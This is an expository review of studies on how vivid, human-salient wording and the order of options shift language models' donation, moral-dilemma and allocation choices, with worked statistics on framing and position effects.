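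Later data support only half of this explanation. Feelings do seem to go with giving, but identifying a victim does not reliably arouse them. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, distress was again associated with larger offers, and more strongly than in the original, but it averaged 5.03 with the child's identifying details and 5.04 without them. Lee-Robbins and Adar likewise found that people who felt more upset donated more, while the type of video had little effect on most feelings. Even in the first study by Small and colleagues, Rokia's letter raised far more money than the statistics without producing significantly stronger reported feelings.

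A second explanation is that people respond to the share of a group that is harmed or saved. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues illustrate this in *Numbing or sensitization?* with a choice between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 (41%) and saving 4,500 out of 250,000 (1.8%). An earlier study had found that people preferred the first, but Majumder and colleagues cite the replication by Ziano and colleagues as a reason for caution about that finding. Under this explanation, Baby Jessica attracted so much money because she was a group of one, so rescuing her would save the whole group. The share can't explain everything in the early studies, because Small and Loewenstein kept the group the same in both versions and still found a difference.

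The third explanation is attention. People may think longer about a specific individual and form a more coherent picture of one person than of a crowd, so that person's interests get more weight. Small and Loewenstein describe several such psychological theories, but they didn't measure attention, and their results can't separate its effect from that of emotion.

These explanations lead to different predictions for a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing but may have no feelings. If the effect requires sympathy at the moment of choice, a model without feelings should respond the same way to "has drawn two patients" and "will draw two patients". But a model could learn from text that people help a named child, and reproduce that choice without feeling anything, so a shift in its answers would not be evidence of sympathy.

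A model that imitates text might also show a larger effect than people do. Its training data probably include charity appeals, accounts of Baby Jessica and many summaries of the early experiments, while the failed replications are more recent. A researcher could check for this by comparing the well-known letter about Rokia with a new appeal that has the same structure. A much larger shift from the Rokia letter would suggest that the model had learned the published result.

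The share explanation, which does not depend on feelings, predicts that a model will reject Option A more often if the prompt describes the victims as two of the 40 patients on a ward than if it describes them as two of the 12,000 patients the hospital treats each year. Both descriptions can be true, but those two people are 5% of the ward's patients and about 0.02% of the hospital's yearly patients. If this explanation is right, naming the same group in the abstract and human-salient versions should remove most of the effect.

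If the attention explanation is right, vividness should help whichever side of the trade-off receives it. A detailed account of what the hospital could do with the saved money should make the model choose Option A more often, whereas an explanation based on sympathy for victims gives no reason to expect that. Asking the model to restate both the deaths and the saving before it chooses should also shrink the effect, because neither would then be easy to overlook. The attention mechanism inside a language model is something different. It calculates how much each token draws on the others, and a detail can receive a large weight without having much influence on the answer, so researchers have to test this explanation through the model's choices.

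## How human-salient wording moves model choices

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave the letter about Rokia and the matching famine statistics to 16 language models in March and April 2026. The models came from nine organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and the study's ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers.

In the basic prompt, the model has just earned an imaginary $5 for a survey and can donate any of it to Save the Children for a food crisis in Africa. It reads either Rokia's letter or the statistics, picks a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5, and rates how upset and sympathetic it feels. Raiyan also used the same kind of letter for four other children, and four paraphrases of the statistics.

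As in the human experiments, the two letters differ in their stakes as well as their wording. The comparison therefore measures the identifiable victim effect in models, and only part of any difference could come from the framing.

### The average and the spread

Across 3,726 answers in the first experiment, Raiyan reports an average gift of $4.06 when the appeal identified a child and $3.79 when it used statistics. The difference is 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Raiyan describes this as about twice the human average of 0.10 for a single victim, but that average does not include a later correction for publication bias, which brought the human effect close to zero.

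The 0.22 effect also seems to come from only about half of the 3,726 answers. The p value reported with it fits roughly 1,850 answers, and the results for individual models add up to 1,823. A breakdown by temperature covers all the answers and gives an effect of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at 0.7. Weighted by the number of answers, the two temperatures average to a gap of about 17 cents and an effect of about 0.13, close to the uncorrected human figure.

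The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Identified child | Statistics | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
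| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight models gave significantly more to the child, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave significantly less. Two others always gave $5, so they could not show an effect. If each model counts as one observation, the average effect is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. This interval doesn't quite rule out an average of zero across models in general.

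The individual rows are also less certain than their p values suggest. At temperature 0.7, 13 of the models gave 50 answers to each kind of letter. The mean of 50 whole-dollar answers can be any multiple of 2 cents, but all 26 means are multiples of 20 cents. This is probably because ten runs of the same text nearly always gave the same amount, which leaves about five independent answers per kind of letter instead of 50.

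The framing effect changed direction between temperature 0 and 0.7 in two models. It went from 0.44 to −1.57 in GPT-5.2 and from −0.39 to 2.64 in GPT-OSS-120B.

Raiyan attributes much of the spread to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer as an assistant. The best evidence is the pair of Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters. The effect was 1.38 standard deviations in the tuned version and 0.47 in the base version, which had only learned to predict text. But the gaps in dollars were similar, at $0.99 and $0.86, and the tuned model's effect was larger mostly because its answers varied less. The tuned model always gave the child the $5 maximum, so its gap might have been wider without a cap. The smaller pair is inconclusive because the tuned model always gave $5 and the base model often failed to produce a usable answer.

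### Asking the model to reason first

People who think analytically tend to give less to an identified victim, so Raiyan expected the same from models that reason step by step before they answer. An experiment with 8,238 answers tested three kinds of reasoning instruction:

| Instruction before the answer | Identified child | Statistics | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
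| Think about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Only gifts to the child rose, even though the first instruction also told the model to consider how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, which might seem to favour the statistics. Raiyan suggests that a model builds on its own sympathetic sentences, so that each step strengthens the next, but acknowledges that this explanation still needs checking against the reasoning the models wrote. A simpler explanation is that a model thinking about impact finds more to say for Rokia, because only her letter describes what a gift would do.

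The near-tripling from 0.15 to 0.41 also depends on the baseline. Without a reasoning instruction, the gap was 17 cents in this experiment but 36 cents in the control condition of another experiment with the same letters. With the general instruction, it was 42 cents.

The instruction about lives saved per dollar removed the gap, mainly by increasing donations to people described by statistics. Raiyan recommends this kind of prompt for systems that allocate aid. But the prompt tells the model which consideration should decide the matter, so the result reveals little about what the model would weigh without that instruction.

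Telling models about the identifiable victim effect did not reduce it. In an experiment with 3,798 answers, some prompts included an explanation that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. Gifts to the child stayed the same, but gifts to victims described by statistics fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. In the study by Small and colleagues, the same lesson had reduced people's gifts to the child. The models nearly always recognised the effect when asked, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the result. When the prompt instead included a blunter paragraph describing the preference as irrational, with an instruction to be consistent, an effect of 0.27 remained.

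Raiyan also gave models either five arithmetic problems or five questions about feelings before the donation task. Gifts to the child averaged $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings, while gifts in response to statistics hardly differed. The experiment had no version without a warm-up task, so we can't tell whether the arithmetic lowered gifts or the questions about feelings raised them.

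One experiment showed each model both causes at once and asked it to split the $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected, and itself. On average, models gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. The gap between the two causes was $1.19, compared with 16 cents when models saw only one of them, which is evidence against Raiyan's conclusion that seeing both causes together weakens the effect. Of Raiyan's experiments, this one came closest to a choice between a described person and a statistical group, and most models favoured the person.

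### The same children with and without details

A later experiment comes closer to changing only the description. The model reads about either one child or eight at a medical centre in Africa who may die of malnutrition and a treatable illness without more funding. One version gives only these facts, while the fullest adds names, ages and small biographical details, such as Rokia's braids and her walks to the village well.

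| Description | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full story | $3.59 | $3.59 |

Both increases are statistically significant, at 0.25 and 0.38 standard deviations. Kogut and Ritov found that details helped only a single child, but with the models, details helped the group more. This is a better test than comparing Rokia's story with the statistics, because the danger and the proposed treatment are the same in both versions. But the full story also adds facts a donor might care about, including the children's ages and, for Rokia, a weight of only 28 pounds.

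The result depends heavily on which texts are compared. When Raiyan compared one sick child with regional health statistics, the effect was about 1 standard deviation, roughly five times the headline figure. Models gave $4.08 to a child in Appalachia and $2.88 in response to statistics about the region, and for Mali they gave $3.80 and $2.80. But a model could reasonably give more to the child simply because her life was in danger and she needed a specific treatment, while the statistics described widespread poverty and illness without a treatment to pay for.

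The number of victims raises a similar problem. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one hungry child to $2.38 for three million. Raiyan compares this to psychic numbing, people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number grows. However, $5 might feed one child for days but would make no visible difference to three million, so a smaller gift is not clearly a failure to take the larger number into account.

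### Vivid options against plain paraphrases

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried more deliberately to hold the facts fixed. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 two-option decisions drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage exercises, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They changed the wording along three dimensions.

Suppose a moderator must decide whether to censor a post. Value-tinted narration rewrites the scenario to stress a particular value. A post with a harmful ideology might be described as unsafe for people, or as a contested idea that opens a debate. The temporal slice rewrites the options to stress consequences that come soon or much later. Narrative vividness rewrites an option as an action scene, so censoring the post becomes hitting the censor button and stopping the post from spreading.

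The researchers recorded which option a model chose in the original wording, then rewrote the problem to discourage that choice. In the vividness test, they described the rejected option vividly and left the chosen option's wording unchanged. In the temporal test, they gave the rejected option short-term wording and the chosen option long-term wording. In the value test, the new scenario stressed a value that favoured the rejected option. The model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers counted the majority answer as its choice.

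The outcome is the flip rate, the share of decisions in which the model's choice changes when the description changes. Because models sometimes change their choice after any rewording, Hwang and colleagues also measured flip rates for plain paraphrases, which the table gives in brackets.

| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
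| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted narration produced 15 to 26 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing, and the temporal slice produced 7 to 18 more. Vividness produced no more flips than paraphrasing in any of the three models. Vivid wording changed 17.4% of Llama's decisions, but ordinary rewording changed just as many, so that figure alone doesn't show that vividness has an effect.

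There is one sign that vividness has an effect. Hwang and colleagues separately counted flips that came with a large change in the answer probabilities. These made up 9.2% of Llama's decisions after vivid rewrites and 1.0% after paraphrases. The differences were smaller for Mistral (8.2% against 6.1%) and Qwen (13.2% against 10.1%). Another table in the same paper lists Llama's vivid-rewrite figure as 3.8%, so the size of the effect for Llama is uncertain.

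The researchers also used a logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate calculations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. After vivid rewrites, Llama's calculations moved towards words such as "tie". The prompt allowed "tie" as an answer, but the researchers excluded every response other than A or B from the analysis. If vivid wording makes a model more undecided, the flip rate would not fully capture that effect.

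### Whether the facts stayed the same

Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate each rewrite from 1 to 5 on whether it kept the original facts, showed the intended framing, avoided open advocacy and read naturally. They regenerated rewrites that scored below 3 on keeping the facts or avoiding advocacy, or below 2 on framing or naturalness. The rewrites that passed averaged 4.44 on keeping the facts for value-tinted narration, 4.95 for the temporal slice and 4.92 for vividness. Three human annotators gave similar average ratings on a sample.

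These checks are better than none, but a passing score of 3 allows one or two added or missing details. The checks also missed some changes entirely. In one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The value-tinted version calls the sacrifice the only path to survival, which the original does not. In a temporal example, funding for a community's "immediate needs" becomes funding for its "enduring needs". Hwang and colleagues present both as examples with perfect scores.

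The temporal dimension has a deeper problem, because the timing of a consequence is part of the outcome. Someone might sensibly prefer food this week to food next year, so extra flips after a temporal rewrite could be responses to a different outcome rather than to different wording.

The vividness rewrites keep the facts fairly well, but they don't quite test human-salient wording. They make an action more immediate and concrete without necessarily drawing attention to the people it affects. In one example, a judge learns of a new ruling during jury instructions. In the vivid version, a clerk "snaps an alert" into the judge's hands, which emphasizes the clerk's movement without drawing attention to the defendant. Some value-tinted rewrites do mention the people affected, such as one that describes the harmful post as unsafe for people. Others stress free expression, security or tradition,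 and the flip rates combine them all. FRAGILE therefore gives good evidence that livelier verbs alone have little effect on model choices, but it doesn't establish whether mentioning people would have more.

### Making decisions steadier

Hwang and colleagues also propose VALIGN, a three-step method to reduce flips. One step adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, for the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and follow its core values. The other two steps change the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer.

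To find a direction for the model's values, the researchers ask what criteria it uses to make decisions and record the hidden state this produces. They then compare hidden states for original and reworded problems, and extract the four directions in which temporal and vivid rewrites move them most. When the model faces a new decision, VALIGN adds the value direction and removes the four framing directions:

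h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Here h is the original hidden state, w is the value direction, α sets how strongly to add it, and v₁ to v₄ are the framing directions. In a two-dimensional example, suppose h* is (3, 4) and the only framing direction is (1, 0). The second step removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4), so the model continues without whatever the first number represented.

| Model | Original flip rate | System prompt with a general appeal to values | Full VALIGN |
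|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

These rates are averages over the three kinds of rewrite. The middle column comes from a separate test that left the hidden state unchanged. For Qwen, a sentence in the system prompt produced almost all of the improvement, but the full method added much more for Llama. Vividness showed small reductions of 2 to 4 percentage points, as expected, since it had caused no extra flips.

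Llama's final rate of 13.2% is below its original rate of 18% to 23% for plain paraphrases. VALIGN therefore seems to make the model less likely to change its answer, whatever the reason. That could be useful, but consistent answers can still be bad.

Average flip rates rose to between 51% and 53% under two more familiar prompts, which told models to evaluate the options objectively. Two unrelated coin tosses differ half the time, so the instruction probably changed the models' answers in general rather than making them more sensitive to framing. The researchers also note that such prompts change the original answers.

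### Screams, outcomes and family members

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found clearer shifts when the added wording concerned the people affected. They tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could help someone. In one, the model must choose whether to kill the leader of a criminal gang, which is the only way to save the gang's hostages.

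GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. The emotional variant describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, with details such as terrified screams. The consequentialist variant states the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. The relational variant replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so hostages, for example, become "your family". The final set had 302 original dilemmas and 138 emotional, 269 consequentialist and 178 relational variants.

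Each model answered every version 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of three question formats and two option orders. The experiment measured the change in the model's probability of breaking the rule. Because this change can be positive or negative, random switches caused by rewording should mostly cancel out in the average. This experiment therefore has less need of a paraphrase baseline than FRAGILE, which needed one because a flip rate counts every switch regardless of direction.

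With the original wording, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it under each variant, with most shifts between 5 and 15 percentage points. Averaged over models, the consequentialist variant had the largest effect, followed by the emotional and relational ones, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, shifting most under the emotional and relational variants.

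Models that kept the rule more firmly in the original dilemmas shifted by about as many percentage points as the others, which is a larger shift in log-odds. They were therefore no less sensitive to the changes.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and showed each person only one version of any dilemma. The people moved in the same direction but by different amounts:

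| Variant | Human shift towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Relational | 12.2 points |
| Emotional | 10.5 points |
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points |

People responded most strongly to family ties, while most models responded most strongly to stated benefits. Models and people also differed in which dilemmas shifted their choices most. For the emotional variant, the correlation between human and model shifts across dilemmas ranged from −0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.61 for OpenHermes 2.5. With at most 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and only two of the six models in that comparison reached that level.

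How much of this is framing depends on the variant. The relational variant adds a morally relevant fact because it changes who is in danger, and many people think they have stronger duties to their families than to strangers. The emotional variant adds evidence of suffering, which a model can treat as a reason to act, since hostages who scream in terror are probably worse off than hostages the prompt doesn't describe.

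The consequentialist variant comes closest to restating what the original already implies, since killing the leader obviously saves lives if it is the only way to save the hostages. But "greater loss of life" adds that more people would die otherwise than the one the model kills, which the original may leave open. This variant is also the least personal of the three, and it had the largest average effect on models, which is hard to explain if models respond mainly to emotional detail.

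All three variants stress the people whom breaking the rule would help, and never the gang leader's fear or family. If a vivid description of him reduced the probability of killing him by a similar amount, that would suggest models favour whichever person the prompt describes most fully. The three variants can't distinguish that preference from a general willingness to break rules when the prompt gives more reasons to do so.

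### Taking the other person out of view

If human detail moves a choice towards the people described, removing it should move the choice away from them. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, using the dictator game. In this game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. A player who cares only about money would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to half.

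Cook and colleagues describe this behaviour with a standard model of inequality aversion. For a player who has at least as much as the other, it can be written as:

utility = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Giving away $1 costs the player $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so it is worthwhile if 2β exceeds 1. A player therefore shares equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps everything if it is below. The researchers' estimates suggest that the models' choices show more aversion to unequal outcomes than people's choices usually do in such experiments.

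When the social context was masked, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves, which is the payoff-maximising choice. Switching from first-person to third-person wording also changed their allocations systematically. Asking a model to adopt a persona had a weaker effect.

This fits the pattern from the donation and hostage prompts, but masking can remove a fact along with the emphasis. In an invented example, one prompt asks the model to divide 100 tokens between itself and another player. A second asks how many of 100 tokens to convert from currency A to currency B, when the model's reward is whatever remains in currency A. The model's own payoffs are the same in both, but unless the second prompt mentions that another player receives currency B, the model has no reason to think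 that keeping the tokens leaves anyone worse off. A model with a β of 0.8 should share equally in the first case and keep everything in the second, with no change in its preferences.

Another possible cause is that the models recognise the game. Cook and colleagues found signs of familiarity with the literature on such games in the models' written reasoning, and they did not try to separate its effect from the models' preferences. A model that recognises the dictator game may draw on the fact that people usually share, or infer that a fair answer will look better, while a currency exchange provides neither cue. A cleaner test would avoid the familiar game and keep the other player in both prompts. One prompt would list payoffs for "recipient 2", and the other would describe the person who receives them.

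### The size of the shift on one scale

The donation and dilemma effects look similar in size when both are expressed in log-odds. Raiyan's average effect of 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations converts to roughly 0.24 to 0.40. Sauter and Schirmer typically found shifts of 5 to 15 percentage points, which equal 0.25 to 0.69 for a model that breaks the rule 25% of the time. Both effects are far smaller than the shifts in the disease problem and the deadly vote.

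On average, models favour the people a prompt makes salient, and the shift in allocations under masking is consistent with this. But these estimates come from prompts that also changed the facts, so they are better treated as a rough upper limit on the average framing effect. FRAGILE comes closest to holding the facts constant, and its vivid rewrites caused no more flips than paraphrases did. On this evidence, human-salient wording with added facts moves a typical model by about 5 to 15 percentage points, and nobody has yet shown a reliable shift from the wording alone. Individual models can move much further, or in the opposite direction, as GPT-5.2 did with Rokia.

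The studies also cover models unevenly. Raiyan tested the large commercial models available by early April 2026, but not on matched descriptions. The main FRAGILE results come from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had to answer in a single token, although Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and closed models. Cook and colleagues used only open-weight models, most of them with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off for their main results and found only marginal differences when they switched it on. Most of the evidence on reasoning models therefore comes from donations, dilemmas and allocation games in which the facts changed along with the wording.

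## Position effects and their size beside framing effects

Human-salient wording, even with added facts, typically changes how often a model chooses an option by 5 to 15 percentage points. Moving an option from first to second place can have a much larger effect. If an experiment lists the protective option first under one wording and second under the other, the difference in choices may look like a framing effect even if the wording had no effect.

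Researchers usually protect the estimate of a framing effect from position effects by counterbalancing the order of the options. Sauter and Schirmer presented their moral dilemmas in two option orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asks models to pick the morally worse of two situations, also presents both orders and calls this standard practice. Counterbalancing also lets researchers measure the position effect and compare it with the framing effect.

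### Place, label and answer word

Suppose a prompt offers the water company's plans as "A: switch to the cheaper process" and "B: keep the present process". To reverse the order, a researcher would normally swap the two texts and leave the letters in place. The present process then moves from second place to first, and its label changes from B to A. If the model now picks it more often, it might be favouring the first option or the letter A.

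Printing B above A in some prompts separates the effect of an option's label from the effect of its place. For example, a model might add 0.8 log-odds to whichever option comes first and 1.2 to whichever is labelled A. In the normal swap, an option moves from "B, second" to "A, first" and gains 2.0. When B is printed above A, the option moves from "B, first" to "A, second", so it gains 1.2 and loses 0.8, a net gain of 0.4. Half the sum of the two results is the label effect (1.2), and half the difference is the place effect (0.8). Most published position effects come from the normal swap and combine the two effects.

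A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve of switching to the cheaper process?" might reject the plan, but it might also tend to produce the word "no" or pick whichever answer the prompt prints last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million calls. Huang presented each dilemma in four versions, using either "approve" or "oppose" and printing either "yes" or "no" first. A consistent model should endorse an action at the same rate in all four.

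The word effect is the endorsement rate when "yes" endorses the action minus the rate when "no" does. The position effect is the rate when the endorsing answer comes first minus the rate when it comes last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a word effect of −70 percentage points and a position effect of −21, so it leaned towards "no" and towards the last answer. When "yes" came first in the prompt, the two effects added up to a 91-point gap between the "approve" and "oppose" questions. When "no" came first, they partly offset each other, leaving a gap of 49 points. These figures are somewhat uncertain because fewer complete sets of answers were usable than planned.

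Even this test can miss a preference for the affirmative verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning effort set to none, had a word effect of only −3 points and looked nearly unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied the letters, the order and the question independently, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, whichever letter stood for it. A reaction against the word "yes" may have cancelled this preference in the original format. GPT-4o-mini favoured the word itself. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that it answered "Yes" to a trolley problem even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

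A choice between two described outcomes avoids the answer word, but place and label remain.

### Framing and position in one table

The simplest experiment that measures both effects has four versions of the prompt, with each wording in each order. Here is an invented result, showing how often a model chooses the protective option:

| Wording | Protective option first | Protective option second | Average |
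|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Human-salient | 88% | 45% | 66.5% |
| Average | 84% | 37.5% | |

The framing effect is the difference between the row averages, 66.5 − 55 = 11.5 points. The position effect is the difference between the column averages, 84 − 37.5 = 46.5 points, about four times as large.

With the abstract wording, the log-odds of choosing the protective option are 1.39 when it is listed first and −0.85 when it is second. With the human-salient wording, they are 1.99 and −0.20. The human-salient wording therefore adds 0.61 when the protective option is first and 0.65 when it is second, an average of 0.63, while listing the protective option first adds an average of 2.21. In percentage points, the wording seems to matter nearly twice as much when the protective option is second, where it adds 15 points instead of 8.

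Now suppose the researcher shows the human-salient version only with the protective option first and the abstract version only with it second. The model chooses the protective option 88% of the time in the human-salient version and 30% in the abstract one, so the researcher reports a framing effect of 58 points, five times the true figure. With the opposite pairing, the rates are 45% and 80%, and human-salient wording would seem to make the model 35 points less protective. The size and even the direction of the reported effect therefore depend on which option order the researcher uses with each wording.

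Choosing the order at random for each run avoids this on average, but small samples can still be uneven. If each wording gets 20 runs, and the protective option comes first in 12 of the human-salient runs and 8 of the abstract ones, the expected rates are 70.8% and 50%, a gap of 20.8 points instead of 11.5. Counterbalancing puts the protective option first in exactly 10 runs of each wording. The researcher still needs enough runs, since the framing estimate has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 runs per cell.

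Ten options can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, which is too many to test, so researchers often use a Latin square, a set of ten orders in which every option appears once in each position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this design for 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflect different cultures. It found little position bias across 17 models and attributes this to the design. But a Latin square spreads a position effect evenly over the options without making it smaller. For nine of the ten cultures, the models still favoured the answer when it was listed first. For example, 15.6% of choices of the Confucian Asian answer came from prompts that listed it first, compared with the 10% expected without a position effect.

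### When order decides almost every answer

A strong position effect can hide a framing effect even in a counterbalanced experiment. Suppose a model picks the protective option 99% of the time when that option is listed first and 1% of the time when it is listed second, an average of 50%. If human-salient wording adds the same 0.63 log-odds as before, the two rates become 99.5% and 1.9%, and the average rises by only 0.7 percentage points. The same shift would raise the rate by 15 points if order had no effect and the model chose the option half the time in either position.

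This is called saturation. Choice probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to further pressure, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the wording had almost no effect. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages recovers the 0.63 in principle, but this requires distinguishing 1% from 1.9%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,000 runs of each wording with the protective option second, so reading the token probabilities is much more efficient where possible.

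Strong preferences cause saturation too. Huang models this with a logistic curve:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, and θ is the model's position on a dilemma, estimated from separate numerical ratings. The effect of the answer format is m, which shifts answers in opposite directions in the two versions of the question. The parameter s is how gradually the model's answers change as θ moves from one side to the other.

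With invented values of m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model that is evenly divided on a dilemma (θ = 0) chooses the action 88% of the time in one version and 12% in the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99.995% and 99.8%. The format shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but it changes most answers in the first and almost none in the second.

A model can look unbiased for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning effort set to none, was close to evenly divided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no effect of the answer word, which is good evidence that the word doesn't sway it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average effect, but it was closely divided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests sizeable pulls towards "no" and towards the first answer. Similarly, in a framing experiment, if a model nearly always rejects Option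 A in the water case, a small difference between wordings doesn't show that it ignores wording. The researcher could raise the saving until the model is roughly divided, then compare the wordings again.

### Breaking ties or distorting preferences

Position effects tend to be strongest when the options are similar in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports this for models that judge pairs of answers. The effect could be harmless if the model has no preference between the options, but order might also lead it to pick an option it would otherwise rank lower.

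Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to tell these apart by changing the temperature. A weak preference that stays hidden at temperature zero can become visible at temperature one, where the answers vary. They classify a preference by how the model behaves over both orders:

| Preference | Temperature zero | Temperature one |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Picks the same option in both orders | Picks that option more than half the time |
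| Fragile | Picks whichever option is in the favoured place | Picks one option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Picks whichever option is in the favoured place | Picks each option half the time |

The paper's example shows how a fragile preference works. A model assigns a value of 5 to option *a* and 5.1 to option *b*, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, it picks *a* when *a* is first (5.2 against 5.1) and *b* when *b* is first (5.3 against 5). Each option wins once, as if the model were indifferent. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first option's value, the model picks *a* 62.5% of the time when *a* is first and *b* 87.5% of the time when *b* is first. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, so the model's preference for *b* becomes visible.

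In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose between wall colours for a child's room and between résumés. Each model was given one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, for 12 pairs in total. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time on every pair. At temperature one, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 pairs.

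That is good evidence that order does more than break ties, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose pairs in which neither colour consistently won, so it is unsurprising that order decided all 12. Many of the overridden preferences may also have been slight. In the résumé test, they highlight a case in which one résumé was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the other, a split of 60 to 40. But some preferences were stronger. Three of the colour pairs had p values below one in a million, which requires a split of at least roughly 75 to 25 with 100 answers per pair.

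All three models also tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different quality levels. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the top two levels and the second colour in the bottom two. This could matter for human-salient wording, which may make both options in a tragic choice sound worse. Suppose that under abstract wording a model picks the protective option 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, and that under human-salient wording these rates are reversed. The average across both orders is 60% for each wording, so the average framing effect is zero, even though the wording changed the rate by 20 points in each order, in opposite directions. No experiment described here has tested whether human-salient wording shifts position preferences in this way.

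Names also affected the choices. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, although Yin and colleagues had rotated the names between résumés and picked names meant to avoid racial and ethnic associations. A researcher who names the people in a human-salient prompt should rotate the names as well as the order, because a model's preference for one name could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of naming people at all.

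### Measured comparisons

In one recent test, how a text was described had a much larger effect than its position. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", as the answer to a question. One text was an official guideline and the other a recent team update. For each of 13 word pairs, Fitch varied which text came first and which word each text recommended, so that a bias toward one word could not affect the result. In pilot tests without this step, such biases produced a false swing of 1.58 log-odds.

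The description of the source had an average effect of 1.054, about four times the 0.265 for position. Both figures are half-effects, measured from a neutral midpoint. The full differences, which are comparable with the invented table above, are 2.11 and 0.53. By Fitch's formula, the model favoured the recent update and whichever text came first. These effects imply that the model would choose the update's word about 79% of the time if the update came first and 69% if it came second, so swapping the texts would not usually change the choice.

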